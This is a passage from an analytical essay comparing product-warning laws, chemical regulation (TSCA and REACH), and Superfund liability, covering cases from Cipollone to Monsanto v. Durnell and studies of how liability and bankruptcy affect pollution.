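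As the 1969 deadline approached, the FTC revived its proposal and the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television. Congress responded with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which imposed the broadcast ban, a substantive duty, and changed the warning to say that smoking "is dangerous". The FTC extended the warning to print advertisements in 1972. But the act also barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health governing how properly labelled cigarettes were advertised or promoted.

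### Which of Rose Cipollone's claims survived

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. She and her husband had sued three cigarette companies in New Jersey, and their son continued the case after both died. A jury awarded the husband $400,000 because Liggett, one of the companies, had broken promises in its advertising. The jury awarded her estate nothing because it found her 80 percent responsible, for knowingly taking the risk.

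The companies argued that the label laws protected them from liability for anything they did after 1965. Stevens concluded that the 1965 act only stopped legislatures and agencies from prescribing other warnings, so it did not bar lawsuits. He read the 1969 act more broadly, because a duty that a court enforces through damages is also a "requirement". Even so, that act barred a claim only if the duty behind it was a state rule about smoking and health that applied to advertising or promotion.

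| Claim about conduct after 1969 | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements should have carried more or clearer warnings | Barred | This is a state requirement about advertising |
| Advertisements played down the official warning | Barred | Forbidding this is the reverse of requiring a warning |
| The companies were careless in testing and research | Survived | The duty does not concern advertising |
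| A company broke a promise made in an advertisement | Survived | The company took on the duty itself |
| The companies lied about important facts, or conspired to | Survived | The duty not to deceive is general and not specific to smoking |

Only four of the nine justices fully agreed with the analysis of the 1969 act. Three others would have allowed every claim, and Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for them, called the result "little short of baffling". The remaining two would have barred more claims. The family dropped the case later in 1992 rather than go through a second trial.

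### What the lawsuits forced out

The ruling left fraud as the most promising claim, but a plaintiff needed evidence of what the companies had known. In 1994 the press obtained internal papers from Brown & Williamson that a paralegal had secretly copied. In one from 1963, the company's lawyer described nicotine as addictive. Mississippi sued the industry that May to recover what it had spent on treating poor smokers, and most other states followed. Because the plaintiffs were states rather than smokers, the companies could not tell a jury that the plaintiffs had knowingly taken the risk. The states mostly alleged fraud, conspiracy and breaches of consumer law, which did not require them to show that the labels should have said more. Minnesota's lawyers obtained more than 30 million pages of company documents.

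In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies, after the other four had settled separately. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. They gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, promised not to target young people, and put their documents on public websites. The contract created substantive duties, some of which the states could not have imposed by law. In 2001, for example, the Supreme Court used the 1969 act to strike down Massachusetts's limits on outdoor cigarette advertising. The payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so the settlement gave the states a financial interest in the industry's survival.

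The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, relying partly on evidence that companies controlled nicotine levels. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four in 2000. One of its main reasons was that Congress had already created a separate scheme for tobacco, starting with the 1965 label. Congress gave the FDA authority in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which Philip Morris, the largest company, supported. The agency can now set standards for cigarettes and must review new products before sale, but it cannot ban cigarettes outright.

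The label laws therefore delayed stricter rules in at least two places. Warnings in print advertisements came seven years later than the FTC had planned, and FDA authority came thirteen years after the agency first claimed it. It is less clear that the 1965 Congress would have passed anything stronger. The broadcast ban also came only four years after the first label, though the pressure for it came mainly from the two federal agencies. The 1998 settlement is the strongest evidence for litigation, because the lawsuits produced its duties directly. The lawsuits' part in the 2009 law is harder to separate from a change of government and Philip Morris's support. But the company documents did much to discredit the industry's denials, and the label laws could never have produced them, because a company could comply by printing a sentence that Congress had written, whatever the company knew.

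### Pesticide labels before Roundup

A pesticide maker drafts its own label, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks it against safety data before the product goes on sale. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947, the Secretary of Agriculture registered pesticides but had no final power to refuse one until 1964. In 1972 Congress turned this labelling law into a licensing law. The EPA must now conclude that a pesticide will not cause unreasonable harm and that its label carries every necessary warning. Public concern about pesticides, rather than anything the labels contained, seems to have been the main cause of this move to stricter rules.

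The 1972 law let states restrict or ban a pesticide, but barred them from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. For at least a decade, makers either didn't use this clause as a defence to lawsuits by injured customers or failed when they tried. After *Cipollone*, most federal appeals courts accepted the defence.

The Supreme Court narrowed the pesticide-label defence in 2005. Twenty-nine Texas peanut farmers had sprayed Strongarm, a new Dow weedkiller whose label recommended it wherever peanuts grow. They alleged that it stunted their crops in their alkaline soil, and that Dow should have known it would. Before the next season, the EPA approved a new label for Texas and two nearby states, telling farmers not to use Strongarm on alkaline soil.

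In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Dow's argument that federal law barred any claim that would push it to change its label. Claims over design, manufacture, testing or broken promises do not set requirements for the label, so they can proceed even if losing one would prompt the maker to rewrite it. A failure-to-warn claim does set a requirement for the label, but it can proceed if the state's requirement matches the federal one. For example, a jury could not hold a maker liable for printing "Caution" where an EPA regulation assigns that word to the product.

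Dow had warned that juries in fifty states would set a "crazy-quilt" of standards. The Court answered that such lawsuits predated the 1947 act and that nobody had shown they caused real hardship. It also thought the lawsuits could improve labels, because a lawsuit may expose a danger that leads the maker or the EPA to revise the warning. Lawsuits could not improve cigarette warnings in the same way, because Congress had fixed the wording on the packs.

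### The glyphosate cases

The next dispute was over Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, and its main ingredient, glyphosate. The EPA first approved Roundup in 1974, without a cancer warning. Since 1991 it has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as a probable cause of cancer. The international agency judges whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the EPA estimates the risk at the doses people are likely to encounter. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate.

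Lawsuits soon followed the 2015 classification. At the first trial in 2018, a California jury awarded a school groundskeeper $289 million, which judges later cut to about $20 million. By February 2026, Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, had won 13 jury verdicts and lost 11, according to Fortune (2026). One Georgia jury awarded $2.1 billion. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) reports that Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion.

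That February, the company proposed a class settlement worth up to $7.25 billion over as many as 21 years to resolve most remaining and future claims. Bayer's *Monsanto announces Roundup™ class settlement agreement to resolve current and future claims* (2026) presented the deal and the company's pending Supreme Court case as two parts of one strategy. Farm Policy News reported that average payments would range from $10,000 for people diagnosed at 78 or older to $165,000 for some who fell ill young after long exposure. A Missouri judge gave the deal preliminary approval and set a hearing for August 2026.

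The lawsuits also changed what Monsanto sold. It phased out glyphosate in its products for home gardeners, which the EPA had never asked it to do, and Bayer said in 2021 that the only reason was to limit litigation. If glyphosate does cause cancer, liability protected people whom the label had failed to warn, but if the EPA is right that it doesn't, the lawsuits cost the company billions and took a useful product off the shelves without any health benefit.

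### Monsanto v. Durnell

John Durnell had used Roundup for about twenty years when he developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), reasons as follows:

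1. A duty to warn that a jury enforces is a state labelling requirement.
2. Before the EPA registers a pesticide, it must find that the label has all the health warnings it needs.
3. The maker must then use that label, and may face penalties if it changes a hazard statement without approval.
4. A state demand for a cancer warning is therefore "in addition to or different from" the federal requirement, and federal law preempts it.

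The Court had reached the same result for medical devices in 2008, under a nearly identical clause. The Court distinguished *Bates* because the peanut farmers in that case had complained about how well Strongarm worked. The EPA stopped checking effectiveness in 1979, but it does examine cancer risk.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. The pesticide act provides that registration is no defence to a charge of selling a mislabelled pesticide, so Jackson argued that the EPA's approval cannot settle whether a label is adequate. In 1999 the agency approved a Roundup label without a warning that the product might leak onto the user, and within about a year it had penalised Monsanto for selling the product under that label. The majority read the provision as covering only the EPA's own enforcement and thought it very unlikely that the agency would punish a firm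 for using an approved label, although it had done so in the Roundup case.

The makers base their case on uniform labels and the regulator's expertise. After the oral argument, Monsanto said in a statement that state warning claims would create a "patchwork of 50 different warning labels". During the argument, Durnell's lawyer said that the law must be the same everywhere but that juries may find the facts differently. Monsanto's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied in closing that this would be "worse than 50 states" because "every jury is a new day", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit*. Durnell's trial lasted nine days, while the EPA, as Monsanto stressed, had studied glyphosate for fifty years and approved hundreds of Roundup labels without a cancer warning.

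Plaintiffs answer that the EPA's expertise depends heavily on data from the firm. A brief from the *Bates* case, published by the campaign group Beyond Pesticides, made this point and added that the EPA had not finished re-examining many old pesticides. The *Durnell* majority pointed out that makers must report new evidence of harm, the EPA reviews each registration every fifteen years, and anyone may petition it to act. But the first safeguard relies on the firm's honesty and the other two on the agency's time, and litigation has uncovered things they missed. In 2025 a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had declared glyphosate safe, because documents from the Roundup lawsuits suggested that Monsanto employees had helped to write it. The retraction shows that a lawsuit can test evidence that an agency might take on trust, though many other studies support the EPA's view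 on cancer.

The law firm Bergeson & Campbell expects plaintiffs to turn to the remaining claims of defective design, negligent testing, fraud and broken promises, and a state may still ban a pesticide outright. Dechert, another firm, thinks the ruling covers other products governed by similar laws, such as over-the-counter medicines and cosmetics, while The Regulatory Review expects little effect beyond pesticide labels. The opinion lists similar clauses in other statutes, so Dechert is probably right about the products those statutes cover. The ruling gives companies little help where Congress has written no such clause.

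### Laws that leave lawsuits alone and laws that replace them

Congress has written label laws of both kinds, sometimes for the same industry.

| Law | What it says about state rules | Effect on failure-to-warn suits |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, 1965 | No other health statement on packs or, until 1969, in advertisements | Left alone |
| Cigarettes, 1969 | No state "requirement or prohibition" on advertising | Barred where they attack advertising or promotion |
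| Pesticides, 1972 | No labelling requirement "in addition to or different from" the federal one | Allowed in 2005 if they matched federal law, barred in 2026 over health warnings the EPA had reviewed |
| Smokeless tobacco, 1986 | No other required health statement, but damages suits may continue | Left alone |
| Tobacco products, 2009 | State product liability law is unaffected | No new bar, though the 1969 one remains |

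The 1986 act is the clearest evidence that a single national warning can exist alongside lawsuits. It barred states from prescribing their own wording, but people could still sue a maker that printed the official warning. Makers consider this unfair, and their complaint is stronger for pesticides, because a pesticide firm cannot change a hazard warning on its own.

In Shavell's terms, barring a claim over a particular failure reduces the chance of a suit over it to zero. The firm in the earlier example would then save nothing in damages by buying the $40 million precaution, even if it could pay for all the harm. Whether the public gets anything in return depends on what the firm must do to earn the protection. A pesticide maker has to submit test results and persuade the EPA that its product is safe enough to sell. A cigarette company only had to print a one-sentence warning. An Illinois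 proposal to exempt AI developers that publish reports raises the same concern that the public would get little in return.

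## Industrial chemicals, 1976 to 2026

The EPA has to approve a pesticide before anyone can sell it, but for forty years American companies could sell most other chemicals without showing that they were safe. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers most chemicals other than food, medicines, cosmetics, tobacco and pesticides, including solvents, flame retardants and the ingredients of plastics. It gave the EPA broad powers to collect information but little power to act on it. The European Union collects similar data under REACH, its chemicals law of 2007, and has restricted many more substances than the EPA has under TSCA.

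### A reporting law with a weak power to act

TSCA's inventory of chemicals in commerce had about 62,000 entries when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and all of them could stay on sale unexamined. A company planning to make a new chemical had to send the EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days ahead, giving the chemical's identity, its expected uses and volume, and any test results the company already had. If the EPA did not object in time, production could start. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out in 2005 that companies did not have to run any tests for the notice. By then, the EPA had still acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals submitted for review.

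Companies also had to report how much they made of many listed chemicals, and to tell the EPA at once if they learned that one might pose a substantial risk. To require new tests, the EPA had to issue a rule, which needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. If nobody had tested an old solvent for cancer, for example, the EPA could struggle to order a test because it lacked the kind of evidence the test might provide.

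To limit or ban a chemical, the EPA had to show an "unreasonable risk", which it interpreted as requiring it to weigh the harm against the cost of a rule. It then had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. If a company sued, the agency had to support its findings with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than courts apply to most federal rules. The only exception was PCBs, the oily insulating fluids in older electrical equipment, which the act itself banned.

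By 2006 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals, according to GAO. The EPA had also persuaded companies to volunteer data on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in the largest amounts, but the industry had made no such commitment for more than 200 others. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* counted five chemicals or classes of chemical that the EPA had restricted by 2013, including PCBs and asbestos.

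Missing data only partly explains the EPA's limited regulation of chemicals. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that the agency had complete test data for six chemicals but had not finished assessing any of them. In 1991, auditors found that it had never decided what level of risk would make it act.

### The asbestos ban of 1989

Asbestos should have been easy to regulate. There was overwhelming medical evidence that this heat-resistant mineral fibre causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in July 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in stages over seven years. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

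Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but objected mainly that the EPA had worked out the costs and benefits of only two choices, a total ban and no rule at all. The judges held that, to satisfy the "least burdensome" requirement, the agency had to start with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and show that each step short of a ban would leave too much risk.

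The court also examined the ban product by product and found that for some products it compared much less favourably than the average. Banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years for $128 million to $227 million, at least $43 million each. Banning asbestos shingles would cost at least $23 million and save about a third of one life. The EPA replied that it had not counted the benefits after those 13 years, but the judges would not let uncounted benefits decide a case that was not close.

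Brakes accounted for most of the lives the ban was expected to save, and the court was inclined to accept the EPA's figures for them. But the agency had also failed to study properly whether cars with other brakes would stop as safely, or whether some replacement materials caused cancer. Finally, it had introduced a new method for estimating exposure after its hearings ended, so the companies had no chance to challenge it. The ban survived only for new uses and for products that had already left the market.

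Some of these criticisms were fair, and the EPA could have repaired the analysis for brakes. The lasting damage came from the first demand, which meant that an agency responsible for tens of thousands of chemicals would have to cost every milder alternative, use by use, before it could ban anything. Nakayama (1992) cites reports that environmentalists took the ruling as proof that TSCA was inadequate. The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court, and Rothschild (2024) writes that the law was long considered a "dead letter".

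### What lawsuits did in the meantime

In 1973 the same court had upheld damages for a dying insulation worker whose suppliers had not warned him about asbestos. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) notes that this ruling opened the modern era of asbestos litigation. Hundreds of thousands of people sued over the following decades. American use of asbestos fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 40,000 in 1990, before the court ruled on the ban. Workplace limits and bad publicity contributed, but few manufacturers wanted to keep making a product that could bankrupt them. TSCA does not bar damages suits, so liability could achieve much of what the EPA's rule was supposed to achieve.

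Liability for asbestos came late because the diseases take decades to appear, and most victims had breathed the dust long before anyone sued. Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 and dozens of other companies followed, so many claimants received only a fraction of their damages. Asbestos litigation had both of the problems Shavell described, late lawsuits and judgment-proof firms, on a very large scale.

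Lawsuits also exposed failures to report. In 2001 Rob Bilott, a lawyer representing a West Virginia farmer whose cattle had died, sent the EPA documents showing that DuPont had known for years of health concerns about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. The EPA then accused DuPont of withholding information that TSCA required it to report, and in 2005 DuPont agreed to a settlement worth $16.5 million. The next year, eight companies promised to phase out PFOA by 2015. The reporting duty had been in force since the 1970s, but the EPA learned of the withheld information only because a private plaintiff could demand a company's files.

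### The 2016 reform

Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, began trying to rewrite TSCA in 2005. His bills made little progress until 2013, when he partnered with David Vitter, a Republican from Louisiana, which has a large chemical industry. Lautenberg died within weeks. The act named after him passed the House in 2016 by 403 votes to 12.

The American Chemistry Council, the main trade association, supported the bill. States had begun to write their own rules because the EPA was not acting. Several had banned BPA, a plastics ingredient, from baby bottles, and others had restricted flame retardants. California, Maine and Washington were drawing up lists of suspect chemicals, as were large retailers. Manufacturers preferred a stronger federal law to many different state laws, provided that it displaced them. Environmental groups split over that condition. The Environmental Defense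 Fund supported the bill, but many others feared losing state regulation.

The bargain Congress struck has several parts. Once the EPA restricts a chemical or clears it, states generally cannot impose a different restriction on the same uses, and they face a pause while a review is under way. Older state rules, state reporting laws and damages suits all survive. In return, the act

- removed the "least burdensome" test and told the EPA to judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost;
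- let the agency order tests without first showing that a chemical might be dangerous;
- required a safety finding before a new chemical goes on the market;
- made the EPA keep at least 20 older chemicals under review, and write a rule, normally within two years, for any that poses an unreasonable risk.

The last change matters most here because it requires the EPA to act on the result of a review. For example, *The Chemical Compound* (2026) explains that the EPA's final finding on the solvent 1,2-dichloroethane in May 2026 started the legal time limit for issuing a rule. The agency still needs enough staff to meet its deadlines, and GAO found in 2023 that poor workforce planning had contributed to missed ones.

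Congress kept the "substantial evidence" test. It also told the EPA to regulate only "to the extent necessary" to remove the unreasonable risk, and companies soon argued that this phrase imposed some of the same limits as the old "least burdensome" test.

### New restrictions, and their retreat

In 2019 the EPA banned methylene chloride, a solvent that can kill in poorly ventilated rooms, from paint strippers sold to consumers. Retailers including Lowe's had already promised to stop selling these products after a campaign by victims' families. The EPA issued its main rules in 2024, and within two years most were at risk of being weakened or overturned.

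| Chemical | What the 2024 rule did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | Banned the remaining uses, with up to 12 years for some chlorine plants | In force |
| Methylene chloride | Banned 40 of 53 uses and set exposure limits for the rest | Struck down in September 2026 |
| Trichloroethylene | Banned all uses, some after long delays | EPA revising it |
| Perchloroethylene | Banned all consumer uses and many commercial ones | EPA revising it |
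| Carbon tetrachloride | Set workplace limits | EPA planning changes |
| DecaBDE, a flame retardant | Left most recycling, disposal and wastewater uncovered | Sent back by a court as too weak |

The EPA under President Trump reopened several of these rules itself. In March 2026 it expected to finish the new perchloroethylene rule in 2027 (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Plans to Issue Revised Perchloroethylene Rule by Summer*, 2026). In July it gave industry more time to install air monitoring and safety equipment for two chemicals (Borst, *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*, 2026). It also proposed to leave some uses and exposures out of future risk evaluations. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes this as a rejection of the previous administration's "whole chemical" approach.

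The court that struck down the 1989 asbestos ban also struck down the EPA's methylene chloride rule. It held that the EPA must evaluate each use separately, not the chemical as a whole, and found no good evidence for the agency's assumption that workers go without protective equipment. The rule set an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 parts per million, compared with 25 under existing workplace rules. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, reports that the court doubted the agency had shown why the lower limit was necessary.

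Yet the danger was hardly in doubt. The EPA's own 2020 review, during Trump's first term, had found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). The court based its ruling on how the agency had built its case, as in 1991.

In 2025 the EPA planned to reconsider its asbestos ban, then decided to defend it. Industry lawyers argued that exposure limits and workplace controls would be enough, and the EPA answered that workers in hot chlorine plants often don't wear their respirators properly. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026), the court dismissed every challenge in November without settling that dispute, because no challenger from industry, the unions or public health groups had proved the kind of injury that gives a party the right to sue. The ban therefore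 stands, but no court has endorsed the reasoning behind it.

Even reporting requirements have been delayed. A 2023 rule required companies to report all PFAS (a large family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOA) they had made or imported since 2011. The EPA repeatedly postponed the deadline and proposed to exempt importers of finished goods. In November 2026, *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule* (Bergeson, 2026) was still outlining possible next steps.

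### REACH: no data, no market

Under the "no data, no market" rule of REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a company may not make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year in the EU without registering it. The required data increase with the tonnage. From 10 tonnes a year, the company must also assess whether people can use the substance safely. Chemicals already on the market had to be registered too, by staggered deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018.

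| Step | What happens | Approximate number by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Companies file data on hazards and uses, usually jointly | 23,000 substances |
| Evaluation | The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks files, and national authorities study suspect substances | At least a fifth of files in each tonnage band, under current targets |
| Authorisation | Officials list substances of very high concern, then move some to a second list whose uses end on a set date unless a company gets permission | 250 on the first list, 59 on the second |
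| Restriction | The EU limits or bans a substance for everyone | 70 entries, some covering whole groups |

DEHP, a plastic softener that can harm fertility, went through most of these steps. It joined the first list in 2008, which obliged suppliers to tell business customers about products containing more than 0.1 percent of it. It joined the second list in 2011, and from February 2015 companies needed permission to use it. In 2020 a restriction covered most consumer products, including imports. In the United States, Congress limited DEHP in toys in 2008 through a separate law. The EPA did not finish its TSCA evaluation until the end of 2025, when it found an unreasonable risk to workers.

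The data are often poor. About three-quarters of the files ECHA checked in 2018 lacked important safety information, although it tends to pick files it suspects. Companies keep their registrations while they fill the gaps, so in practice they can sell chemicals with incomplete safety data. The European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group, estimated in 2022 that officials typically take more than a decade to control a harmful chemical. Companies that apply for authorisation often get it.

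The European Commission promised in 2020 to overhaul REACH, but then repeatedly postponed its proposal. *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that no major changes were expected soon. Scientists were then asking for a safety margin to cover the combined effect of many chemicals, each within its own limit. EU legislators had agreed in June to loosen related rules on labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers.

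### Why the same data had different effects

The obvious explanation is that the two laws differ in who bears the consequences of missing data. Under the 1976 American act, an untested chemical stayed on sale, so a company gained nothing by testing it, whereas REACH bars a company from selling a chemical without data. Before REACH, Europe also let untested chemicals stay on sale, and its record was about as poor as the EPA's. It selected just 141 of the about 100,000 old chemicals on its books for full assessment.

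That explains the 23,000 files better than it explains the bans. The EU prohibited asbestos in 1999, eight years before REACH, and about fifty entries on the restriction list came from a directive that European governments adopted in 1976, the same year as TSCA. Regulators had no registration data for any of these. DEHP's dangers were also well known before anyone registered it. European governments could act because the directive had no "least burdensome" test and European courts overturn such measures only for a clear error. The EPA had more than a hundred studies on asbestos but still lost in court.

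Registration seems to have mattered most for lesser-known chemicals, where officials could not suspect a problem until someone produced data. For well-known hazards, the difference was in what regulators had to prove and how closely judges checked it. The 2016 reform fixed much of the data problem but only part of the problem with proof and judicial review.

| Question | TSCA | REACH |
|---|---|---|
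| When did reporting begin? | 1976, with the inventory in use from 1979 | 2007, with deadlines for old chemicals from 2010 to 2018 |
| When did the first binding duty come? | 1976 for PCBs, in the act itself. A steady programme of restrictions began only after 2016 | Before REACH, under the 1976 directive. The first authorisation bans took effect in 2014 |
| What event prompted it? | Alarm over PCBs in the 1970s, and the spread of state rules before 2016 | No single disaster. Officials had assessed too few old chemicals |
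| Did the reports contribute? | Little before 2016. The asbestos evidence came from medical research | Partly. They helped officials find suspects, but many bans rested on older evidence |
| Could victims sue? | Yes, and lawsuits drove out most asbestos and exposed PFOA | Yes, under national laws, though mass claims are rarer |
| Did the duty last? | Often not. Courts struck down most of the 1989 asbestos ban and the 2024 methylene chloride rule, and the EPA reopened others | Mostly, but the promised strengthening has stalled |

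## Hazardous waste and oil spills, 1980 to 2026: liability first

In December 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), which made companies pay to clean up the waste they had left behind, even if dumping it had been legal at the time. The law restricted very little. Congress had taken almost the opposite approach to chemical products in TSCA, under which the EPA had to justify each restriction in advance. Most people call CERCLA Superfund, after the trust fund that pays for cleanup when nobody else can.

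The scandal behind the 1980 Superfund law was Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, Hooker Chemical filled an abandoned canal with about 20,000 tons of waste. It then covered the canal and sold the land to the school board for one dollar. In the deed, Hooker disclosed the buried chemicals and disclaimed all liability for them. The board built a school on the site, and developers built houses next to it. In 1978, after chemicals had seeped out, President Carter ordered the evacuation of 900 residents. The clean-up lasted 21 years and cost $400 million, according to Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2020).

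### Who has to pay

The EPA can clean up a site and send someone the bill, or order that party to do the work. EPA's *Who can be a potentially responsible party at a hazardous waste site?* lists four groups: the current owner or operator, whoever owned or ran the site when the dumping took place, anyone who arranged for the disposal (usually the factory that produced the waste), and any haulier who chose the site. As EPA's *Superfund Liability* explains, their liability is:

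- retroactive, so it covers waste dumped before 1980;
- strict, so following industry standards is no defence;
- joint and several, so one firm may owe the entire cost if nobody can separate the harm that each firm caused.

According to the EPA, the government only has to show that a firm sent waste of the same type as the waste found at a leaking site, not that the firm's own barrels leaked. Congress deleted the words "joint and several" from the bill to get it passed, but the courts then interpreted the law to include joint and several liability.

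Suppose four factories sent solvents to the same landfill, where the liquids mixed, and only one of the four is still in business. The clean-up will cost $40 million, close to the average of about $43 million at the EPA's priority sites.

| Firm | Share of the waste | Condition | Cost in proportion to waste | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Bankrupt | $20 million | Nothing |
| B | 25% | Dissolved | $10 million | Nothing |
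| C | 15% | Bankrupt | $6 million | Nothing |
| D | 10% | Solvent | $4 million | $40 million |

Firm D pays ten times its share. It may sue the others for a contribution, but they have no money left. If C had survived, a judge who divided the bill by volume would charge C $24 million and D $16 million. D could owe only $4 million if it proved that its drums had lain in a separate corner and never mixed with the rest. Courts rarely accepted such arguments until 2009, when the Supreme Court approved a rough division that left two railway companies with 9 percent of the cost of one site. *Tomorrow’s News Today* (2014) says that ruling "breathed some life back into" the defence.

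In Shavell's terms, the scheme addresses two weaknesses of liability, because officials don't have to trace the harm to one firm and need to find only one defendant with money. But the deterrent is uneven, because A, B and C escape, and D's own care barely affects its bill once its waste is in a shared landfill. D's best protection is to produce less waste, treat it at the factory, or check carefully who runs the landfill and who else uses it. The purpose of retroactive liability is to raise money, since it cannot deter dumping that has already happened.

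### Did firms handle waste more carefully?

Many states passed smaller versions of Superfund at different times, some with strict liability and some without, so their effects can be compared. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) related accidental releases between 1987 and 1995 to these laws and found that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe. The result depends on a statistical correction, as Austin and Alberini acknowledged in a 2001 version. The correction is needed because states with many spills may adopt strict liability in response, which could make the law look useless in a simple comparison. It is sensible, but it works only if the researchers correctly modelled why each state chose its rule.

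In states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases, perhaps because they had specialised in the riskier work. An earlier study, Alberini and Austin's *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, found that small firms caused a disproportionate share of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine in those states. For halogenated solvents such as methylene chloride, the liability rule made no difference. The small-firm pattern fits the judgment-proof problem, in which firms with little to lose can take on work that has become too dangerous for larger ones.

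A large company can get similar protection by putting a risky plant into a subsidiary. Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay cleanup costs that its subsidiary couldn't. In some regions, a parent had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Elsewhere, it had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests. A parent now has to pay only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting plant itself.

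Parent companies in some regions therefore gained protection immediately, while the law elsewhere hardly changed. Akey and Appel used companies in those other regions as the comparison group. They examined the yearly emission reports that plants owned by 6,953 parent companies sent to the EPA from 1994 to 2003.

| Outcome at plants whose parents gained protection | Change relative to other plants |
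|---|---|
| Toxic releases to the ground | Up 5–9% |
| The same, where the parent was publicly traded | Up about 17% |
| Changes to production that reduce waste | Down 15–17% |
| Output and employment | No clear change |
| Ground releases at plants with no parent company | No clear change |

The plants polluted more because they did less to prevent waste, not because they produced more, and most of the effect came from the subsidiaries closest to insolvency. Plants without a parent company showed no change, which suggests that nothing else in those regions caused the rise. About 85 percent of the records show no release to the ground, which can distort percentages, but the increase was similar (7.5 to 9.6 percent) among plants that had already reported some in 1997.

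Companies near bankruptcy behave similarly even where a permit binds them. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 bankrupt firms that had permits to discharge into public waters, and matched each of their facilities with five similar ones. As bankruptcy approached, the firms broke their permit limits about 50 percent more often than they had four or more years earlier, and discharges of at least twice the limit became about 75 percent more common. After the firms filed for bankruptcy, compliance returned to its old level. Ohlrogge's main explanation is that creditors with something to lose had replaced owners with nothing left to lose, and that bankruptcy also makes it easier to borrow money for repairs. The permit limits are substantive duties, so financial distress weakens direct rules as well as liability.

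Bankruptcy law can change what creditors stand to lose. For years, companies could often shed clean-up orders in bankruptcy like other debts. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that Apex Oil still had to clean up contamination from before its bankruptcy, which would leave less money for lenders. According to NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy*, Ohlrogge found that companies operating only in that court's region then cut toxic releases at their own sites by 12 to 30 percent, and that many of their lenders wrote stricter terms on waste into new loans. The sample has only 55 firms, according to the finance scholar Laura Starks. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) also found lower bond prices, more expensive loans and less pollution among firms near bankruptcy that released the chemicals the ruling covered.

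DuPont was large and not close to bankruptcy. Rob Bilott's lawsuit exposed its PFOA pollution, which eventually cost the company about a billion dollars. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used DuPont's internal papers to argue that polluting was still rational. Prevention would have cost less than the harm to people's health, but DuPont had good reason to expect that nobody would find out. In a case like this, an effective reporting duty would deter more than higher damages.

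### Legal bills and the loss of insurance

Superfund can make any one liable firm pay for an entire clean-up, which gives every firm a reason to fight over liability. Private parties had spent about $11.3 billion at Superfund sites by the end of 1991. RAND's *Fixing Superfund* attributed 36 percent of that, roughly $4 billion, to transaction costs, meaning lawyers' fees and other expenses of deciding who should pay. Transaction costs made up 32 percent of spending for liable firms and 88 percent for insurers between 1986 and 1989. Much of the insurers' money went on disputes with their own customers over whether old policies covered the clean-up.

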